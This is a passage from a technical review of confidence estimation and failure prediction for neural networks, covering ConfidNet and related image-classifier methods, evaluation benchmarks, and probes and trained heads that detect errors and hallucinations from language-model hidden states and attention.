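| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 / 0.454 | 0.921 / 0.464 | 0.885 / 0.381 | 0.921 / 0.499 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 / 0.720 | 0.861 / 0.726 | 0.842 / 0.668 | 0.863 / 0.737 |
| CamVid (pixels of road scenes) | 0.844 / 0.485 | 0.846 / 0.494 | 0.683 / 0.204 | 0.850 / 0.505 |

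ConfidNet scored highest in every row, but its AUROC was only 0.002 to 0.007 higher than that of softmax confidence. Its gains in area under the precision–recall curve were larger, especially on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions still accepted 63% of errors with ConfidNet, compared with 68% with softmax confidence.

Trust Score did well on the simplest images and badly on the harder ones. Corbière and colleagues suggest that distances become less meaningful when the vectors have many dimensions. Searching for neighbours also takes a lot of computation. On CamVid, where every training pixel is a possible neighbour, they had to use a small random sample, which may have contributed to the low score.

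Tsiligkaridis (2020) found larger gains in *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, which trained a similar network to predict true class probability without fine-tuning the convolutional layers. AUROC rose from 0.892 to 0.929 on CIFAR-10, from 0.868 to 0.887 on a 20-class version of CIFAR-100, and from 0.849 to 0.871 on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. It stayed at 0.919 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

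It is less clear how much the classifier's own features contribute. In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) repeated the ConfidNet experiments and averaged five runs. On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence and ConfidNet before fine-tuning both had a precision–recall area of 0.713. Training ConfidNet's copied layers raised its area to 0.736. By this measure, the existing features seem to have added nothing on CIFAR-100, although they did help on MNIST and in Tsiligkaridis's tests. The second set of convolutional layers could have improved the result simply by adding capacity, but ConfidNet also beat an ensemble of two classifiers.

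### Too few errors to learn from

A failure predictor most needs examples of the classifier's errors, but a well-trained classifier makes few errors on its training images. The CIFAR-100 classifier got 95.6% of its training images right but only 66.0% of validation images. Tsiligkaridis warns that such an imbalance between correct and incorrect predictions biases the learned scores towards "correct".

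Corbière and colleagues also trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data instead. For CIFAR-100, that tenth contains roughly 1,700 errors, compared with about 2,000 in the other nine tenths. The precision–recall area barely changed. For MNIST, the classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both parts, so the smaller part contained far fewer errors. For the simplest network, the area fell from 0.573 to 0.334, below the 0.377 of softmax confidence. ConfidNet also fell below softmax on the other MNIST network and on SVHN. A larger held-out set would contain more errors but leave less data for training the classifier.

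Errors are scarce, so true class probability is a better training target than right-or-wrong labels because it also distinguishes among correct predictions. A correct prediction made with probability .55 gets a different target from one made with .99. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on right-or-wrong labels instead, its area under the precision–recall curve on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.499 to 0.480. Later predictors for language models mostly rely on right-or-wrong labels because free text has no fixed list of classes, and therefore no true class probability.

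### Other ways to learn confidence

ConfidNet uses one layer of the classifier, while meta-models like those Chen, Navrátil and colleagues published in 2019 use several. A linear classifier on each of these layers learns to predict the image's class from that layer alone. A second model, such as logistic regression or a set of decision trees, takes these predictions as input and learns to predict whether the base network's answer is right. It can use disagreement between layers, which the last layer alone does not show.

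SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019, trains the classifier and the rule for abstaining together. One output predicts the class, and another gives each image a selection value g_i between 0 and 1. With ℓ_i for the classification loss on image i and C for the desired coverage, the main part of the loss is

(Σ g_i × ℓ_i) / (Σ g_i) + λ × max(0, C − average g)²

The first term rewards low loss on the selected images. The second prevents the network from doing so by selecting almost nothing. A third output learns to classify all the images, so that the shared layers also learn from the rejected ones. This design lets the classifier specialize in the selected images, but a user who wants a different coverage should ideally retrain the network.

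DeVries and Taylor's 2018 method lets a network ask for hints during training. Alongside its class probabilities p, the network outputs a confidence c, and training replaces p with

p′ = c × p + (1 − c) × y

where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss is the cross-entropy of p′ plus a penalty of −λ log c, so hints cost something. Take λ = .1. If the network gives the true class .05, full confidence costs 3.00, while a confidence of .2 costs only 0.37. If it gives the true class .95, full confidence costs 0.05 and a confidence of .2 costs 0.17. Low confidence therefore pays only when the network expects to be wrong. DeVries and Taylor designed the method mainly to detect images unlike the training data.

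### A benchmark with more kinds of failure

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on different tasks and with different measures. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor's method and several others in one benchmark. It did not include SelectiveNet, but it included Deep Gamblers, which also trains a classifier with an option to abstain.

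The benchmark covers errors on ordinary test images and on images that differ from the training data. Some of the changed images have one of 15 kinds of corruption, at five strengths. Others show a known class in a new subtype or setting, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape or tissue slides from another hospital. Others belong to classes that the network never learned, so every prediction on them is wrong. The six training sets are SVHN, the two CIFAR sets, wildlife photographs (iWildCam), tissue slides (CAMELYON) and ImageNet photographs (BREEDS).

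Jaeger and colleagues compared these methods with softmax confidence, entropy, the largest logit, and Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes. They tested all of them on convolutional networks and many of them, but not ConfidNet, on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For the transformers, they added a score based on the distance between an image's features and those of each class.

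None of the proposed methods beat softmax across the range of failures. Softmax confidence, whether from a single pass or averaged over 50 dropout passes, was best or close to best on every ordinary test set and every shift except new classes. When the new images came from an unrelated dataset, the largest logit and the distance score did best.

ConfidNet's results on ordinary test images depend heavily on the measure. The table lists AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better), followed by AUROC.

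| Training set | Softmax, one pass | Softmax, 50 dropout passes | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 / 0.891 | 52.6 / 0.902 | 143 / 0.708 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 / 0.938 | 7.79 / 0.943 | 8.30 / 0.938 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 / 0.892 | 6.93 / 0.906 | 5.04 / 0.956 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 / 0.874 | 67.0 / 0.875 | 72.7 / 0.889 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 / 0.937 | 5.23 / 0.941 | 5.32 / 0.942 |
| SVHN | 4.85 / 0.929 | 4.75 / 0.930 | 4.81 / 0.929 |

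ConfidNet ranked errors much better than softmax on CAMELYON and much worse on iWildCam. On CIFAR-100, it had the best AUROC but the worst AURC of the three methods.

### When rounding weakens the softmax baseline

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. In the usual 32-bit format for storing probabilities, the top class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads the others by about 17. Predictions with leads of 18 and 25 therefore get the same confidence score, even though their logits differ.

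Vision transformers often have leads this large. Switching the softmax calculation from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 for the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.889 to 0.944 on BREEDS. If a new method beats a 32-bit baseline on such a network, rounding error in the baseline may account for the whole advantage. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a temperature before applying softmax.

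Rounding probably doesn't explain ConfidNet's early gains, which came from convolutional networks. In the benchmark, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers gave nearly the same AUROC for these networks, but storing the logits in 16 bits lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.937 to 0.920.

### The same question in medical imaging

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, reached a similar result with a different measure. They compared nine confidence scores, including ConfidNet, Trust Score, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and DOCTOR, which uses the sum of squared softmax probabilities. None consistently beat softmax confidence across the six datasets, which covered abdominal CT scans, colon tissue, kidney cells, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal photographs.

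They relied on AUROC and on the share of errors a system accepts when it accepts 80% of correct predictions, because AURC also improves when the classifier is more accurate. For example, combining three networks in an ensemble raised accuracy on the kidney cells from 66.3% to 68.2%, but ensembles did not rank their remaining errors consistently better than a single network.

Trust Score did well on some of the datasets but poorly on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the network's features. A score based on distance to the nearest class gives little information about whether a prediction is correct when the classes are not well separated.

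### Why the early gains and later results differ

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of measure. Corbière and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and asked which score ranked its errors best. Jaeger and colleagues object that AUROC can favour a method that makes the classifier less accurate. Suppose a classifier makes ten errors and a confidence score has an AUROC of 0.80. If the method's training causes ten more errors, and the score ranks all of them below every right answer, AUROC rises to 0.90. AURC avoids this problem because it depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

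A score can also lose on AURC because of the classifier it comes with. On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues chose for each method whether to train the classifier with dropout. The classifier used for softmax confidence was 75.1% accurate, and the one used for ConfidNet was 73.3% accurate. In their rounding experiment, softmax confidence had an AURC of 77.4 on a CIFAR-100 classifier that was also 73.3% accurate, which is worse than ConfidNet's 72.7. ConfidNet therefore kept its ranking advantage at equal accuracy, but plain softmax with a more accurate classifier made a better system. The five-run experiments by Corbière and colleagues had already shown this pattern on CIFAR-100, where ConfidNet had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout but a worse AURC (108 against 101).

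Accuracy can't explain the medical result, since Bernhardt and colleagues used measures that exclude it. The reason may be that they did not tune the main model further while training ConfidNet, so their version probably lacked the fine-tuned copy that provided the gain on CIFAR-100. Results also depend on the images used, and an early advantage of less than 0.01 in AUROC could easily disappear on other data. The collapse on iWildCam is a ranking failure, so a different measure would not remove it.

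The 2024 paper that proposed AUGRC used this measure to re-test 13 confidence scores on the same six datasets, and the ranking of the scores changed substantially on five datasets. Small differences in the AURC table are therefore weak evidence about which score is best.

A finished model's accuracy is already fixed when a failure predictor is added, so AUROC or excess AURC is the more relevant measure for comparison. On these measures, ConfidNet sometimes helped, and on CAMELYON it helped a great deal. But these experiments give no way to predict whether a new dataset will behave like CAMELYON or like iWildCam, so choosing between ConfidNet and softmax requires labelled examples from the intended use.

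## How does a probe learn to predict errors from hidden states?

ConfidNet is trained to predict the probability of the correct class. This target is not available for free text, because a right answer can take too many forms to list. Sampling can estimate how often a model answers a question correctly, but every answer to that question would then get the same target. Predictors that score individual answers are therefore usually trained on a correctness label y for each answer, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

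The simplest predictor of this kind is a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen model.

### The recipe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, follow a typical procedure:

1. Give the model questions with known answers and store what it writes.
2. Compare each answer with the reference to get its label, and drop refusals.
3. For each answer, store the hidden state h at one chosen token and layer (4,096 numbers for Llama-3-8B).
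4. Fit a weight vector w and a bias b so that p = σ(w·h + b) predicts the label. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability.
5. Repeat this for every layer, and keep the layer with the best AUROC on validation questions.
6. Measure AUROC on test questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

Fitting usually means minimising cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights:

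loss = −(1/N) × Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²

The penalty matters because hidden states have many dimensions. With 4,096 weights and a bias, a probe can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 answers, even if their labels are random, so a perfect score on the training answers is weak evidence that the probe can predict errors on new ones.

Labels can also be wrong because of how the answers were generated. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With a limit of 224 tokens per solution, 60.6% of answers were marked correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers with a readable result were correct. Many of the "errors" under the shorter limit were unfinished solutions, and a probe trained on those labels would partly learn to predict length.

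### A worked example

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the training set had four answers. Neither number alone separates the right answers from the wrong ones, because the first number is 2 for one right answer and one wrong answer, and the second number's range for right answers overlaps its range for wrong answers.

| Answer | Hidden state h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | (2, 1) | 1.5 | .82 |
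| right | (3, 3) | 0.5 | .62 |
| wrong | (1, 2) | −0.5 | .38 |
| wrong | (2, 4) | −1.5 | .18 |

The average hidden state is (2.5, 2) for right answers and (1.5, 3) for wrong ones. If all weights start at zero, the first training step moves w in the direction of the difference between these averages, (1, −1). The last two columns use w = (1, −1) and b = 0.5, the bias with the lowest cross-entropy for these weights. With a threshold of .5, the probe classifies all four answers correctly. A new answer with hidden state (4, 2) would score σ(2.5) = .92.

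Doubling w and b would lower the cross-entropy from 0.34 to 0.18 without changing the order of the scores. Since the four answers are separable, training without a penalty would keep increasing the weights and push every probability towards 0 or 1. With λ = 0.05, the doubled weights have a higher total loss (0.58 against 0.44), so the penalty stops this growth.

### From P(IK) to SAPLMA

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) built an early predictor for language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained the models themselves, rather than only a probe on a frozen network, to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They added an extra output at the last token of the question and sampled 30 answers per question. If 20 of these were right, the training set got 20 copies of the question labelled "known" and 10 labelled "unknown", so the best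 possible output for that question was 2/3.

They fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, so training could have created the signal, whereas a probe can only use what is already in the hidden states. After training on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, a 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new questions from that set. On LAMBADA, where the task is to guess the last word of a passage, AUROC was only 0.606. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data raised it to 0.853. The broader training also raised AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 on GSM8K, which was in neither training set.

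In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier, SAPLMA, to estimate whether a statement is true from a language model's hidden state at the end of the statement, without changing the language model. SAPLMA is a small neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They built 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly from tables of facts, and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They trained SAPLMA on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning facts about the test topic.

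With LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy at the best layer averaged 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. With the older OPT-6.7B, it averaged 71%. The same classifier reached only 54% when it used sentence vectors from BERT, an earlier text model, which suggests that the wording of the statements carried little information about whether they were true.

The model had read these statements rather than generated them. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B generated itself, accuracy at the best layer fell to 64%. The classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true, but just under half were. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, about 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. AUROC was 0.76 without any adjustment, so part of the problem was calibration rather than ranking.

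### Which token to use

A hidden state depends only on the text up to its token. The state at the end of the question can reflect how hard the question is, but it contains nothing about which answer the model will happen to sample. By the end of a long reply, the whole answer is available, but the sentence that determines whether it is correct may be many tokens earlier.

Orgad and colleagues therefore tried probing at the exact answer tokens, the part of the reply that makes it right or wrong. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford". The table shows the AUROC of linear probes at three positions for two instruction-tuned models. WinoBias tests whether a model resolves pronouns correctly when gender stereotypes would lead to the wrong answer.

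| Token | Mistral-7B: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last generated | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token was best in every column, though for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA it beat the last token by only 0.02. Finding it requires prompting another model to extract the answer from the reply. The reply must also contain an answer short enough to extract, which an essay or a summary doesn't.

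Another option is to combine all the tokens. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, record the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles of each number in the hidden state over the whole response. They do this at nine layers, add the changes between layers, compress the result to 896 numbers, and train a classifier on it. Their detector, LOTUS, does not require locating the answer within the response.

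### Which layer to use

Probes usually work best on a layer in the middle or later part of the network. Azaria and Mitchell expected early layers to mainly process low-level features of the text and the last layer to mainly choose the next token. For LLaMA-2-7B, probe accuracy was 83% at layer 16 of 32 and 71% at the last layer. For OPT-6.7B, layer 20 was best on the constructed statements but layer 28 was best on the model's own sentences, and they could not explain the difference.

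Sharma and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, using the percentile summary. On TyDiQA, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, AUROC rose from 0.773 at the input embeddings to 0.890 in the middle layers and fell to 0.838 at the last layer. On TruthfulQA, it rose from 0.823 to 0.879, then fell to 0.838.

An input embedding depends only on which token it represents, so a probe trained on input embeddings can use only the vocabulary of the answers. On TruthfulQA, that was enough for an AUROC of 0.823, and using later layers raised it by less than 0.06. A high AUROC from a middle layer therefore doesn't by itself show that the probe has found an internal sign of error.

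The pattern also varies by model. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, nine early layers did better (0.916) than nine late layers (0.878), so the recipe chooses the layer on validation data. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) chooses the layer, the token position and the strength of the penalty together by five-fold cross-validation. The more combinations a search tries, the more likely it is that the best-scoring one was lucky on the validation questions, so its validation score is not a fair estimate of how it will do on new questions.

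### A linear probe or a small neural network

A linear probe can use only one direction in the space of hidden states. A neural network can combine several directions and fit curved boundaries, but it can overfit more easily.

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the linear probe and the network at predicting success from the question alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems, with a single answer per problem, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and the network 0.83. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming problems, the linear probe reached 0.91 and the network 0.56. But for GPT-OSS-20B on maths, with its reasoning effort set to high, the network did better, reaching 0.76 compared with 0.64 for the linear probe.

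The amount of training data may explain some of this. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) trained both kinds of probe to identify the misconception or concept involved in a problem, rather than to predict correctness. With 565 examples, a two-layer network did worse than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, but by at most 0.032 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally.

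The strongest evidence for using a network instead of a linear probe comes from *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, which trained probes on at least 643,000 examples for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the network's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.10 higher than the best linear probe's. The paper contrasts this result with work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who argue that the signal is a single direction and that logistic regression matches more complex probes.

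However, the training target in that study favours the network over a linear probe. The study appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the appended word matched the answer's correctness. Every answer appeared equally often with a matching and a mismatching word, so its length or style alone could not predict the target. Suppose one direction in the hidden state encodes whether the answer is right and another encodes which word follows it. The target is 1 when both are high or both are low, and no straight line separates those cases from the other two. A linear probe can then succeed only if the language model has already computed the match. Some of the network's advantage may therefore come from its ability to compute the match, and that part would disappear with ordinary correctness labels.

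A linear probe is the sensible default with a few thousand labelled answers. A neural network is worth trying on a larger set, as long as the choice between them is based on performance on validation data.

### When answers to one question land on both sides of the split

Researchers often sample several answers per question to get more training data. If they then shuffle the answers and set a quarter aside for testing, nearly every question ends up in both sets. With ten answers per question, the chance of this is

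1 − .75¹⁰ − .25¹⁰ = .944

If the same question appears in both the training and test sets, a probe can memorise that the model usually fails on it and score higher on the test set by recognising the question.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the split. HARP, an earlier detector whose released code splits by answer, trains a small network on final-layer hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, HARP's AUROC was 0.810 with answers split at random and 0.677 with all answers to a question kept together. LOTUS's AUROC fell from 0.911 to 0.793. The inflation was smallest on TriviaQA, the largest dataset, at 0.02 to 0.06. Inflation as large as that on NQ-Open exceeds most of the differences between methods that papers report, and readers can't detect it from the sizes of the training and test sets. Kirin found that the same kind of leakage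 had inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model.

Even with a clean split, a probe can do well by recognising hard questions. Sharma and colleagues test for this with within-question AUROC, which only compares right and wrong answers to the same question. A score that depends on the question alone gets exactly 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, HARP scored 0.775 across questions and 0.678 within them, while LOTUS scored 0.878 across questions and 0.821 within them.

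Which figure matters depends on how the probe is used. Knowing that a question is hard can help a system decide whether to answer, but not which of several answers to pick. Orgad and colleagues had a probe choose among 30 sampled answers. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on all three tasks they tried, with gains of 30 to 40 points on some groups of TriviaQA questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. The probe must therefore have detected something about individual answers as well as question difficulty.

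### Probes that transfer only between similar skills

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. For Mistral-7B, most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a simple output-side signal that needs no training, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two datasets of factual recall or two of common-sense reasoning. The AUROCs above 0.5 are therefore weaker evidence for a general signal of truth than they appear.

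Orgad and colleagues also used a generous measure that counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, because a probe that ranks answers backwards has still found a related signal. But someone using the probe on a new task without labels couldn't know to reverse its scores. The researchers conclude that models represent several skill-specific kinds of truthfulness, which fits the weak transfer of P(IK) from trivia to LAMBADA.

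### Learning from disagreement instead of labels

If correctness labels tie a probe to its training task, a probe trained on a different target might transfer better. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a linear probe, without reference answers, to predict whether a model's answers to a question would disagree in meaning. For each training question, they store the hidden state from one low-temperature answer, then sample ten more answers and compute the semantic entropy of those ten. They use a threshold to split the questions into high and low entropy, and train the probe, a logistic regression, to predict the group from the hidden state.

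Kossen and colleagues tested this on four question-answering datasets with models from Phi-3 Mini to Llama-3-70B. For short answers, the probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. One of the highest values, for Llama-2-7B on the biomedical set BioASQ, probably reflects a shortcut. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have only a few different meanings, so a probe can predict low entropy by recognising that format.

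Another result is harder to explain by question format. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, even though it was trained without passages.

Entropy probes and correctness probes predicted wrong answers about equally well on the datasets they were trained on. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of correctness probes to 0.028 in favour of entropy probes, depending on the model. Entropy probes did better on datasets that neither had been trained on, by 0.022 to 0.105. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in a model's hidden states because it is a property of the model itself, while correctness also depends on outside facts and noisy labels.

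Sampling ten answers and computing semantic entropy directly was still more accurate than the probe on new datasets. But it takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating a single answer, while the probe adds almost none once trained. A version of the probe that uses the last token of the question was only slightly worse at predicting entropy, and it can run before the model writes anything.

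Training a probe on semantic entropy reduces the need for correctness labels, but semantic entropy misses self-consistent errors, so the probe learns to treat those questions as safe. A correctness probe is at least trained on data that labels such errors as errors.

### Addition, where the mechanism is visible

Most of these experiments show that a probe can predict errors, but they don't show what the probe detects. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using a task simple enough to examine closely, the addition of three-digit numbers. They trained probes that could decode both the sum the model was about to write and the correct sum from its hidden states, even when the model's answer was wrong.

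An error detector can use the hidden states to check whether the answer the model will write matches the correct one. For 347 + 285, the hidden states might indicate that the correct sum is 632 but that the model will write 622. Small detectors trained on the hidden states predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's answer was right. The probes also worked on the steps of written solutions to GSM8K problems that need only addition. The detectors could pick out faulty steps in these solutions for the model to redo.

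Addition is a favourable case for a probe because the two numbers in the question determine the answer, so the model can compute the correct sum and still write a different one. If a person's birthday never appeared in the model's training data, the hidden states contain no correct date to compare with the one it writes. A probe can then detect at most that the date is a guess.

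## What do larger confidence heads and fine-tuned predictors add?

A probe can use only what a small classifier can extract from one hidden state of an unchanged model. A larger predictor can change the hidden states through further training, or use more hidden states along with the model's attention weights. Both approaches have beaten simple probes, but those probes were often weak, and some of the gains disappear on new tasks.

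### Fine-tuning the model to grade answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared three predictors on LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B, Mistral-7B and the chat version of each:

- Probe: a small neural network uses the last layer's hidden state after the model has processed the question and the proposed answer. The model stays frozen.
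- LoRA: the same small network, but training also adjusts the model through low-rank adapters.
- LoRA with a prompt: the model, again with adapters, sees a question about whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The probability of "ii" relative to "i" is the score.

A low-rank adapter changes a layer without retraining all its weights. If W is one of the layer's weight matrices, LoRA leaves W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

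W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the change. Kapoor and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 32. At that rank, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The original model still writes the answers, with the adapters switched off.

For training, they sampled about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks of reading, common sense, science and maths, and held out 2,000 for temperature scaling. The loss is the usual cross-entropy on correctness labels plus a penalty for drifting away from the base model:

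loss = cross-entropy + κ × JSD(P₀, P)

P₀ and P are the next-token probabilities of the base model and the tuned model on the target answer, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with their average M:

JSD(P₀, P) = ½ Σ P₀ log(P₀ / M) + ½ Σ P log(P / M)

The penalty is zero when the base and tuned models agree. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the tuned model gives them 0.5 each, the penalty is 0.10. It mainly improved calibration. Averaged over the six models, it reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716.

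The main test was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. On the multiple-choice version, the probe already beat the scores that need no training. When the models had to write their own answers, good results required adapters, and the version with a prompt did best. About 1,000 labelled examples were almost as useful as 20,000.

To examine what the adapters learn, Kapoor and colleagues kept the correctness labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong answer options, so that only the question could help predict the label. The resulting predictor did about as well as the probe but much worse than one trained on the model's own answers. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model more than which questions are hard.

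The probe in this comparison may have been weaker than necessary because it used the last layer. Azaria and Mitchell's probe had done much better on a middle layer of LLaMA-2-7B. On open-ended MMLU, a classifier trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain nothing from inside the answering model, did as well as Kapoor and colleagues' probe. A probe on a better layer might have closed part of the gap.

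The adapters transferred well to a different question format. After training on multiple-choice questions, LoRA with a prompt scored open-ended answers better than a probe trained on open-ended answers. It also improved the ranking of answers to programming tasks, which were not in the training data. For Mistral-7B, AUROC rose from 0.662 with an untrained P(True) score to 0.851, and ECE fell from 70% to 21%. For LLaMA-2-7B, AUROC rose from 0.569 to 0.800, but ECE worsened from 41% to 46%. That model solved only 3.2% of the tasks, so the predictor must have given its answers an average probability of about 50%. Those scores can still be used to rank the answers, but they are much too high to use as probabilities.

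### Scoring single claims with attention weights

One score for a whole answer is of limited use when the answer is a biography with 17 claims, three of them false. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained "uncertainty heads", which are confidence heads that score each claim separately, mainly from the model's attention weights.

When a layer recomputes a token's vector, attention weights determine how much that token and each earlier one contribute. A layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. A head's attention map is the table of its weights, with a row for each token being recomputed and a column for each token that can contribute.

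The uncertainty head scores a claim in four steps:

1. For each token in the response, collect the attention weights to the few tokens just before it, from every layer and attention head. With the two preceding tokens, which worked best, this gives 2,048 numbers per token for Mistral-7B. Add the log-probabilities of the likeliest next tokens.
2. Compress these numbers into a shorter vector and add a marker for whether the token belongs to the claim.
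3. Pass the vectors of all tokens through a small transformer of one or two layers, so that each token's vector can reflect its context.
4. Average the vectors of the claim's tokens and use a two-layer classifier to estimate the chance that the claim is false.

The head has about 10 million parameters and adds about 5% to the running time. The language model stays frozen.

For training data, the language models wrote 3,300 biographies of fairly famous people. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims (57,671 for Mistral-7B) and labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or too general to check. It reasoned in writing before giving a label, which was much more accurate than labelling directly. Annotating one model's biographies cost about $100.

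The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting unsupported claims by Mistral-7B. The training data covered only biographies. Claim-conditioned probability, an untrained score, adjusts token probabilities for alternatives that mean the same thing. Factoscope is an earlier trained detector that uses hidden states and how token predictions change between layers.

| Topic | Random score | Claim-conditioned probability | SAPLMA | Factoscope | Uncertainty head |
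|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average of seven new topics | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The uncertainty head was best on every topic except landmarks. Adding other topics to the training data improved scores by at most 0.02. A head trained on English biographies written by Gemma-2-9B also worked on biographies in other languages. It scored 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, compared with 0.44 and 0.31 for claim-conditioned probability. In Russian it tied at 0.58 with Lookback Lens, a linear classifier that compares attention to the prompt with attention to the generated text.

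These are fairly mild changes of task, since every prompt asks for a description of something or someone well known. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test claims, so a head that learned GPT-4o's labelling mistakes would raise its test score by repeating them.

Giving a confidence head more of the model's internals did not always help. On validation biographies, a head with attention weights and token probabilities scored 0.642. Adding hidden states lowered the score to 0.589, and hidden states alone scored 0.582. Heads with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while heads with attention weights could train for ten passes without overfitting. Shelmanov and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain a lot of information about the topic, which a predictor can memorise.

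### An attention score that needs no training

If a few attention weights carry much of the information about whether an answer is wrong, a fixed formula might be enough to detect errors. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attention heads usually give a high weight to the preceding token, but that this weight drops when the model writes something false. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B was asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, it said a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. In one attention head, the weight on the preceding token dropped sharply at "falcon".

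Their method, RAUQ, selects the attention head in each middle layer that gives the preceding token the highest average weight. It then computes a confidence c_i for each token from the token's probability s_i, the attention weight a_i on the preceding token, and the preceding token's confidence:

c_i = α × s_i + (1 − α) × a_i × c_{i−1}

The first token's confidence is its probability, and α is 0.2 for base models. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and the preceding token has a confidence of 0.8. Reducing the attention weight from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the token's confidence from 0.69 to 0.31. RAUQ averages −log c_i over the answer for each layer and uses the highest layer average as its uncertainty score.

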